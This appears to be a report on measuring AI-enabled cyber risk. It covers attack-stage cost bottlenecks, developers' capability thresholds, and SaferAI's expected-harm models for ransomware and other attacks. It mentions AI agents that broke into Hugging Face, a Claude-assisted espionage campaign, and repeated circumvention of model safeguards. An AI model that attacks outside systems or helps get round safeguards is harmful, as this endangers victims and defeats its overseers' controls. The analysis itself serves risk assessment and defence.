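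1. Choose typical attacks. The researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with records of real break-ins, and settled on seven typical sequences, including phishing and malware.
2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the stages that cost attackers the most.
3. Test whether AI makes those stages cheaper, by measuring time, reliability, the skill required and how easily the attacker can repeat the work on new targets.
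4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", which can give more weight to common or critical attacks.

For the second step, ten of Google's security specialists estimated the resources a typical Google expert would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The attacks included WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10 per cent of the total.

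| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Preparing the malware or other tools | 36% | 9 |
| Delivering them to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | 4 |
| Installing lasting access | 3% | 2 |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 6% | 3 |
| Carrying out the final goal | 18% | 5 |

One unusually expensive operation, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, inflates the last row. Without it, the final stage averages 11 per cent.

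To see why the bottleneck matters, suppose a gang wants to attack one hospital in four stages, and an AI system makes just one of them 90 per cent cheaper (all figures invented):

| Stage | Cost without AI | Cost of the whole attack if AI makes this stage 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Write a convincing email | $1,000 | $99,100 |
| Study the hospital and its staff | $19,000 | $82,900 |
| Build malware that its security software won't catch | $60,000 | $46,000 |
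| Take over the network | $20,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | – |

The saving follows a simple rule:

Share of total cost saved = stage's share of total cost × reduction in that stage's cost

Even a free and perfect email writer would cut the cost of the attack by only 1 per cent, while the malware tool cuts it by 54 per cent. If the gang expects to collect $50,000 on average, allowing for victims who refuse to pay, only the malware tool makes the attack profitable. Once the malware costs $6,000, studying the hospital and taking over its network make up 85 per cent of the remaining cost, so testers should look at those steps next.

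The bottleneck also depends on how many hospitals the gang plans to attack. It can build the malware once and reuse it, but has to repeat the other stages for each victim. Attacking 50 hospitals would cost about $2.06 million, of which the malware is only $60,000. Making the malware 90 per cent cheaper would save less than 3 per cent of the total, while doing the same for network takeover would save 44 per cent. Google's specialists estimated the cost of repeating single operations, so their percentages are a better guide to a one-off attack than to a campaign against many victims.

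Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, with a limit of 30 commands per attempt. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. They concluded that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is now out of date, as GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded in all of Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting flaws.

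The researchers scored Gemini by its success rate, which isn't yet a cost. If an attacker can retry freely, the conversion is easy:

Expected cost of a stage = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds once in ten attempts, at $50 an attempt, completes the task for $500 on average. On a stage that otherwise costs $20,000, that would save $19,500 despite the low success rate. Anyone scoring cost therefore needs to specify whether the attacker can retry after a failure, which is less likely on a live network.

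Rodriguez and colleagues also argue that tests pay too little attention to evasion and to persistence on a network. Their survey only partly supports this. Installing a means of lasting access was the cheapest stage on average, so automating it would have saved little in most of the 13 attacks. But keeping a backdoor hidden for a year could cost far more than installing it.

### Environment, threat source and capability

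Costs and success rates depend on the circumstances of an attack. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and Concordia AI include these circumstances in their E-T-C analysis. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an assessment of the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible.

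In the case of the gang that attacks clinics, the threat source is the gang, the capability is taking over a small office network, and the environment might be a downloaded model running on rented servers with no monitoring. If the gang has to use a closed model whose provider watches for attacks, the environment changes and the risk may fall, even if the model is just as capable.

The assessor uses these combinations to draw the lines between green, yellow and red zones. The zones work much as they do in Tse and colleagues' framework. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks a specific scenario that could lead to one. In July 2025, the lab found that none of the 18 models it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

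The lab used security puzzles to measure how much a model helps a partly skilled attacker, but the AI agent worked on them without a human. The puzzles therefore tested the agent's capability but not the threat source, which the analysis only described.

A later edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the environment more thoroughly, using 32 simulated settings of four kinds: a single vulnerable machine, a group of machines that often included harmless ones, a chain of machines that the agent had to break into in order, and machines behind a web application firewall. Adding machines lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.47 on single machines to 0.16 on groups, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 0.41 to 0.37. An assessor who tested only single machines would have ranked Gemini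 3 Pro higher, although GPT-5.2 scored more than twice as high on groups, the more realistic setting.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.335 out of 1, and no model completed the full chain. Claude's score may be too high, because Liu and colleagues write that every model failed against all three firewalls, but their results table lists one success each for three models, including Claude. If the text is right, Claude's score should be about 0.27. The finding that models couldn't complete a long attack was outdated two months later, when Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's company network in a 32-step attack.

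### The thresholds developers use

Developers have to turn evidence like this into decisions about safeguards and release. Most do so with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger more testing, stronger safeguards or limits on release. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body, developers prefer them because they are easier to measure than risk itself and closer to it than the amount of computing used in training. (Critics object that they still don't measure harm.)

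The report lists the cyber thresholds of six companies as of January 2026. Condensed, they are:

| Company | What the model would have to do | Does autonomy count? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | In part |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Yes, but it isn't required |
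| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Automatically take over a well-protected company network, find and exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or enable damaging fraud on a large scale | Yes |
| Microsoft | "High": give meaningful help to someone of low to medium skill with highly destructive attacks | Not at this level |
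| OpenAI | "High": remove bottlenecks to larger operations by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Yes |

Most of these describe either a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that can carry out an entire attack by itself. GTG-1002's espionage campaign, which used Claude against about 30 organisations, fits neither description well, because its operators were skilled and approved the important steps. Anthropic's wording would cover a model that helped in this way, because it only requires the model to enhance an attack. The Forum concedes that company frameworks generally neglect highly skilled attackers, although Microsoft's top level, "Critical", does include help for a well-resourced expert.

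The thresholds hardly mention persistence. Anthropic's full text comes closest of the six, mentioning extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. None of the six specifies how long an operation could keep running or whether it could recover after defenders removed it.

None of the thresholds take into account whether a model's weights are released, either. Companies usually treat weights separately, as something to protect from theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 companies' policies, lists weight security among their shared measures. A company can therefore apply the same threshold to a model it keeps on its own servers and to one whose weights it releases. Tse and colleagues propose a lower threshold for open models, which would address this.

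Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that open release helps the company anticipate and reduce risk because it can learn from outsiders' assessments. Those lessons benefit the next model but can't help much with the one already released.

Vague wording also makes the thresholds hard to apply. The Forum points out that companies use "significant", "meaningful" and "material" without defining them, and that there is little agreement on what counts as good security. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times on *Zero Energy*, AISI's hardest simulated network, which might well count as "reasonably hardened" under OpenAI's threshold. Meta's example of a well-protected network has every update installed, so *Zero Energy* wouldn't qualify, because some of its machines lacked recent updates. Meta's wording is easier to check, but it could let a company disregard a model that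 can take over most real networks, which are rarely up to date.

The Forum, much like Rodriguez and colleagues, recommends using bottleneck assessments to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. As in an estimate of marginal risk, testers compare the model with other available resources on five kinds of task: planning an attack, finding unknown flaws, developing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. But companies haven't agreed on what combination of results meets a threshold, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same scores.

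### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act gives these assessments some legal backing. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act itself gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it.

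METR (2025) has published an example of a developer's safety framework, based mainly on the Code's chapter on safety and security. In it, the developer identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. An older version, based on the Code's third draft, lists four known unacceptable risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer has to explain how it will detect and reduce each one.

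Under this approach, cyber offence is a standard part of the assessment, so a developer can't leave it out just because its own policy never mentioned it. But much still depends on the developer's judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that companies' wide discretion and their role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on AI agents.

They also argue that the Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which fits agents poorly. In Booz Allen's tests, for example, an attack harness made Claude Sonnet 5 a far stronger attacker without any change to the model.

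## Can the risk be expressed as expected harm?

A developer that relies on capability thresholds knows when a model needs stronger safeguards, but not how much harm those safeguards will prevent. Finding that out requires estimating the harm itself, which researchers at the safety organisation SaferAI have tried to do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides the task into tracing how a danger leads to harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) develops a general method, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) applies to nine kinds of cyber attack.

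For each kind of attack they calculate expected harm, which is the average cost to victims in a year:

Expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. Its probability of success is therefore also a product, found by multiplying the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Damage is measured in dollars, so a cancelled surgery counts only to the extent that someone has assigned it a dollar value.

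### A ransomware gang and a small firm

The worked example is a gang of about ten people, at roughly OC3 on RAND's scale, that attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. It breaks in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, copies the firm's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. These are the estimates for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help:

| Factor | Most likely value | Plausible range |
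|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Set separately for each step |
| Ransom, averaged over all victims | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The 6.4 per cent comes from nine steps. The hardest is getting malicious code to run (50 per cent), followed by getting in (60 per cent) and moving to other machines (65 per cent). None of the nine is very unlikely to work, but all of them have to. With damage rounded to $0.8 million, the total is:

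10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That is 128 successful attacks a year. About four-fifths of the damage is the cost of recovery, which the gang never receives. If every victim refused to pay, the harm would at first fall by only a fifth, but gangs would then have much less reason to attack.

The figure of ten gangs depends heavily on guesswork. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assume that roughly a third are ten-person gangs, that 40 per cent of those attack firms of this size, that 40 per cent of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of what's left get in through software flaws. Someone who thinks the second 40 per cent should be 80 can double the estimate to $204 million and point to the assumption they changed. Disagreements about whether a model provides "meaningful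 uplift" are much harder to pin down in this way.

They also check the result against known ransom payments. If everyone in the business earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests the ransom estimate is the right order of magnitude, but it doesn't test the recovery costs or any of the separate steps.

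Multiplying most likely values also understates the average, because the ranges stretch further upwards than downwards. A standard approximation for the average of such a range is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, which gives 13.5 gangs instead of 10. Applying it to every factor, with the published ranges as limits, raises the total to about $160 million.

### From test scores to estimates

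To account for AI, the researchers need to know how a model's test scores would change each factor. No data connect the scores to the factors, so they ask experts. SaferAI first tried this on a single step. In the pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told security experts that a criminal group had a 25 per cent chance of successfully creating and deploying malware without AI. They then showed the experts five tasks of rising difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chances if that were the hardest task its model could solve.

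The experts estimated the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of early 2025, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. They disagreed a lot, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

For the December study, SaferAI invited 43 experts, and nine took part. They made estimates for the ransomware scenario above, using Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Each expert had 50 values to estimate, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a session chaired by professional forecasters and estimated everything again. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

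Some of the tests are poor measures of the factors they are used to estimate. Neither benchmark includes any negotiation, so the experts had to judge how well AI would help a gang extract a ransom by looking at its performance on Cybench, which was chosen partly because some of its puzzles involve encryption. Several doubted that a model good at hacking would be any better at negotiating.

Murray and colleagues connect the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which other quantities its probabilities depend on. In this network, the number of gangs, the attempts, the steps and the damage all depend on the benchmark scores, so changing a score changes every factor linked to it.

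A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for yearly harm. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the experts are. Each run uses only one expert's ranges because an expert's estimates may be related. For example, someone who expects many gangs may also expect heavy damage.

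### What the nine scenarios showed

Nine experts could estimate only one scenario, which involved ransomware. For the rest, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five invented roles, such as a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst, and had one human expert check for implausible answers. Claude also estimated the ransomware scenario so that the researchers could compare its estimates with the experts'.

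The table multiplies Claude's most likely values for that scenario. "Late 2025" means a model that solves about 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. "Full marks" means a model that solves the hardest tasks used from both benchmarks.

| | No AI | Late 2025 | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
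| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Harm per year, roughly | $100 million | $250 million | $550 million |

No single step's chance of success rose by more than about 17 percentage points, but the gains multiply, so the chance of a complete attack doubled. The "late 2025" column is now out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network, so the last column probably better describes an attacker with one of today's best models. Its figures may still be too low, because a benchmark can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds the benchmark's hardest task.

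With random sampling and late-2025 AI, 90 per cent of results fall between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. The most common result is around $103 million. It can't be compared with the original $102 million to judge AI's effect, because the first figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is a product of most likely values.

Late-2025 AI raised the average harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The biggest increase was in phishing and invoice fraud by amateurs, where Claude expected AI to help write personalized emails and research the targets. Average harm also rose in data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen access, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity companies.

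No single factor explained most of the increase in every scenario. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly improved their chances of success or made each successful attack more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. AI also didn't consistently help beginners more than experts. The researchers included pairs of small and large victims to test whether AI would let gangs move up to bigger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed signs for sabotage.

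Expected harm apparently fell in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. One is Claude's argument that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The other is that Claude's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, which can lower an average even when the most likely value rises.

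Suppose a successful attack without AI most likely costs $1 million but could cost anything from $0.5 million to $20 million (all figures are invented). The approximation used earlier gives an average of $4.1 million. If the estimate with AI is most likely $1.2 million, with a range of $0.8 million to $2 million, the average is only $1.3 million. The most likely cost rises, but the calculated harm falls by about two-thirds because the estimator left extreme losses out of the estimate with AI.

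The second explanation seems more important. GTG-1002's skilled operators lost time checking things Claude had made up, but they still handed most of their tactical work to it. The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI makes elite attackers less dangerous. Asking the same estimator for both sets of ranges, with and without AI, would remove much of this problem.

### People and models disagreed

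For the scenario that Claude and the human experts both estimated, their probabilities differed by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, so if one estimator's figures for gangs, attempts and damage are each half of another's, the resulting estimate of harm is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase from AI were also much larger than Claude's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

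Eight of the nine scenarios have only Claude's estimates. If the human experts were closer to the truth, the totals for those eight may be far too low, but nobody knows whether they were. A few very high estimates pull up the human average, which lies above the range that contains the middle half of the results.

Neither the experts nor Claude were fully consistent. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Claude sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the question said the model could also solve all the easier ones. Claude's five roles also agreed with each other more than the experts did, but this may only be because they were all versions of one model and not independent.

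Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider comparisons more useful, for instance for deciding which defences to improve first. That is sensible within a scenario, but comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because the narrow-range problem affected some scenarios much more than others.

### Should experts just estimate the total?

One critic of the risk models thought we learn little from multiplying a long list of narrow estimates. The critic preferred to show experts everything known about an AI system and ask them directly how much harm it would cause in a year. Benchmark scores leave out most of what matters about a new system, the critic argued, and experts estimating the total can allow for things the formula ignores.

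SaferAI's researchers replied that people find narrow questions easier to answer and are more likely to interpret them the same way. Older studies of expert judgement also support breaking questions up. A single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from, so it couldn't help a defender choose between options such as better backups and faster updates. But the researchers conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the gain from asking better questions.

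The critic wasn't persuaded by the argument about agreement, because experts who agree on every step but would disagree about the total disagree about how the steps fit together. The organisers have settled that question for them by choosing a formula. The researchers answered that disagreement about a total may only mean that the experts had different attacks in mind. The pilot supports this reply, since two experts misread even a narrow question.

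Much of the dispute is about how the factors affect each other. The formula treats them as independent once the benchmark scores are set, but a more profitable attack attracts more attackers. Each gang in the worked example takes about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If its chance of success doubled, so would its income, and the formula would give a total harm of about $204 million. If the higher income also attracted twice as many gangs, the harm would be about $410 million. An expert can allow for this when estimating the number of gangs, but the method doesn't ensure that this estimate is consistent with the one for the chance of success.

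Defenders also react. If losses rose that quickly, insurers would demand better security and firms would install updates sooner. If that brought the chance of success back to its original level, the harm would drop to $204 million, even with twice as many gangs. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed because its researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. This assumption is plausible for a small firm over a year or so, but it is a strong one over five years, and it pushes the estimates upwards.

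The researchers said they would like to use both methods and compare them. This seems right, because a defender deciding what to fix needs the separate steps, while a government deciding how worried to be needs a total that accounts for how people will react.

Records of real attacks could help settle which method predicts better, but SaferAI has not yet tested its models against them. Such a test would be hard to do well. The worked example predicts 128 successful attacks a year by gangs of one size, using one method of entry, against firms of one size. Victims often don't report attacks, and those who do rarely know how many people attacked them. A broader scenario would be easier to check but harder to estimate. The nine existing scenarios cover only part of cyber crime, so adding them up wouldn't give the total harm.

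### Thresholds built on probabilities

Someone who trusted such estimates could set a limit on harm instead of capability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose moving in this direction in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they criticise the thresholds that AI companies had published by January 2026 for using undefined words such as "significant". They also object to yes-or-no limits, under which a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, however uncertain the measurement.

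They also criticize many of the policies for measuring a new model against earlier AI systems, because risk that builds up in small steps over several releases can then come to seem normal. Another criticism is that the policies concentrate on spectacular attacks, such as taking over a fully updated company network, so a company could miss a large rise in ordinary attacks that had become cheaper.

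A few companies have set numerical thresholds. Magic's includes a tenfold cut in an expert's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's policy would have counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped that test, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

One proposal is to replace single cut-offs with Bayesian networks that combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion. For phishing, a network might include how convincing the emails are, who is sending them, how many of them filters catch and how quickly defenders adapt. It would produce a probability for each risk level (low, medium, high and intolerable), and analysts would update these probabilities as evidence arrived.

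An invented example shows how the updating works. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that most ransomware gangs have adopted AI agents. If the gangs have, a sharp rise in reported attacks is 60 per cent likely this year, and if they haven't, it is 15 per cent likely. The rise then happens:

Chance that gangs have adopted agents = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50 per cent

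Suppose also that the chance of intolerable harm next year is 10 per cent if gangs use agents and 1 per cent if they don't. The rise then increases the overall chance from 2.8 to 5.5 per cent, so a government that had set its limit at 5 per cent would have to act, although no AI model had changed.

SaferAI's network can't be used to reason backwards like this, from an observed outcome to its likely causes, because SaferAI's researchers simplified it to calculate total harm. The Berkeley version would be more useful to a regulator, but it would need far more numbers, many of which don't exist. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data is lacking and that keeping a network up to date takes work. They also warn that security companies may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against.

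The sample threshold they use to explain the method has some of the faults they criticise. It refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift" in threats, which is no clearer than "significant". They admit this and argue that the measurable parts underlying it would make it precise, but that can only work if somebody chooses numbers for those parts.

One of several suggested tests is to give a network only the evidence available before a known event, such as GTG-1002's campaign, and see whether it predicts that event. This is a better test than asking experts whether the diagram looks right. But there are so few public cases that a bad network could pass by luck, and its designers would already know what had happened.

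A network cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. People who might lose their savings or access to their local hospital have little say in whether a company releases a model, so Jackson and colleagues regard the limit as a question for society. Setting a limit also requires choosing which measure of risk it applies to. An attack that costs $100 million every year and one with a 1 per cent yearly chance of costing $10 billion have the same expected annual harm, but a government might tolerate the first and not the second. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss, and that their method handles rare disasters poorly.

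### Where autonomy, persistence and open weights would go

SaferAI's formula has no separate factor for several things that make AI attackers different. Each of them would still change one or more of the existing factors:

| What changes | Where it would enter | How the small-firm model treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Mainly attempts per gang, and the number of gangs able to attack | Indirectly, through benchmark scores |
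| Persistence on a network | Chance of success, and damage | Leaves it out as optional |
| Persistence of an operation | Attempts per gang | Has no separate estimate |
| Weight availability | How many attackers can fully use the model | Assumes that all of them can |
| Human intent | Number of gangs and attempts | Infers it from the type of attacker and attack |

Autonomy could affect expected harm most by increasing the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues estimated that an attempt takes about five days of one person's work, which limits a ten-person gang to around 150 a year. If an AI agent did four-fifths of that work, the same people could make five times as many attempts. Going from 200 attempts to 1,000 would raise the yearly harm from $102 million to $510 million, even if nothing else changed.

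Claude's estimates don't allow for anything like this. Even for a model with a perfect score, the most likely number of attempts rises only to 250, on the grounds that more attacks need more servers and attract more police attention. Those limits are real, but GTG-1002's operators spent minutes approving work that took Claude hours. The estimate for attempts therefore most needs revisiting.

Persistence on a network matters little in this scenario because ransomware gangs usually finish quickly. One security firm reports an average of about 17 hours from break-in to ransom. A spy may need months, so an estimate for espionage would have to make the chance of success depend on time and the daily chance of removal, as in the earlier calculation for a hospital. If attackers persist by trying again after each removal, the analyst can account for this by counting each new attempt as a separate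 attack.

The models also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system and uses it. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people keep getting round safeguards. They suggest that a later version could multiply the harm by the chance of getting unrestricted access. It would be better to multiply only the harm that AI adds, since a gang that can't use the model can still attack without it:

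Expected harm = harm without AI + share of attackers with access × harm that AI adds

Using the rough figures from the table, harm is $100 million without AI and $250 million if every gang uses a late-2025 model. If the provider's safeguards keep out 60 per cent of the gangs, harm falls to $160 million. Publishing the weights would then add as much as $90 million, or less if the gangs already had another open model that was nearly as good. SaferAI's published results assume full access, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of releasing weights.

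Expected-harm estimates include human intent only as the number of people who choose to attack and how often they try, with no separate score. These counts are easier to check than a rating out of ten, but they can change just as suddenly. After police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, the number of groups publishing the names of victims rose from 43 to 68.

A count of attackers also leaves out harm that nobody intends. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI would have counted as zero attackers, just as it would have scored zero for intent. For accidents like that one, the first two factors would have to be different:

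Expected harm = agent runs per year × chance that a run attacks an outside system × chance of success × damage per success

The second factor is propensity, which in the earlier invented example was 200 attacks per million runs. If 5 per cent of those attacks succeed in a year and each success costs $1 million (also invented), the expected harm is $10 million a year. However, the July agents worked together, so real incidents might come in clusters. The same average could mean ten $1 million break-ins every year or one $100 million disaster every decade.
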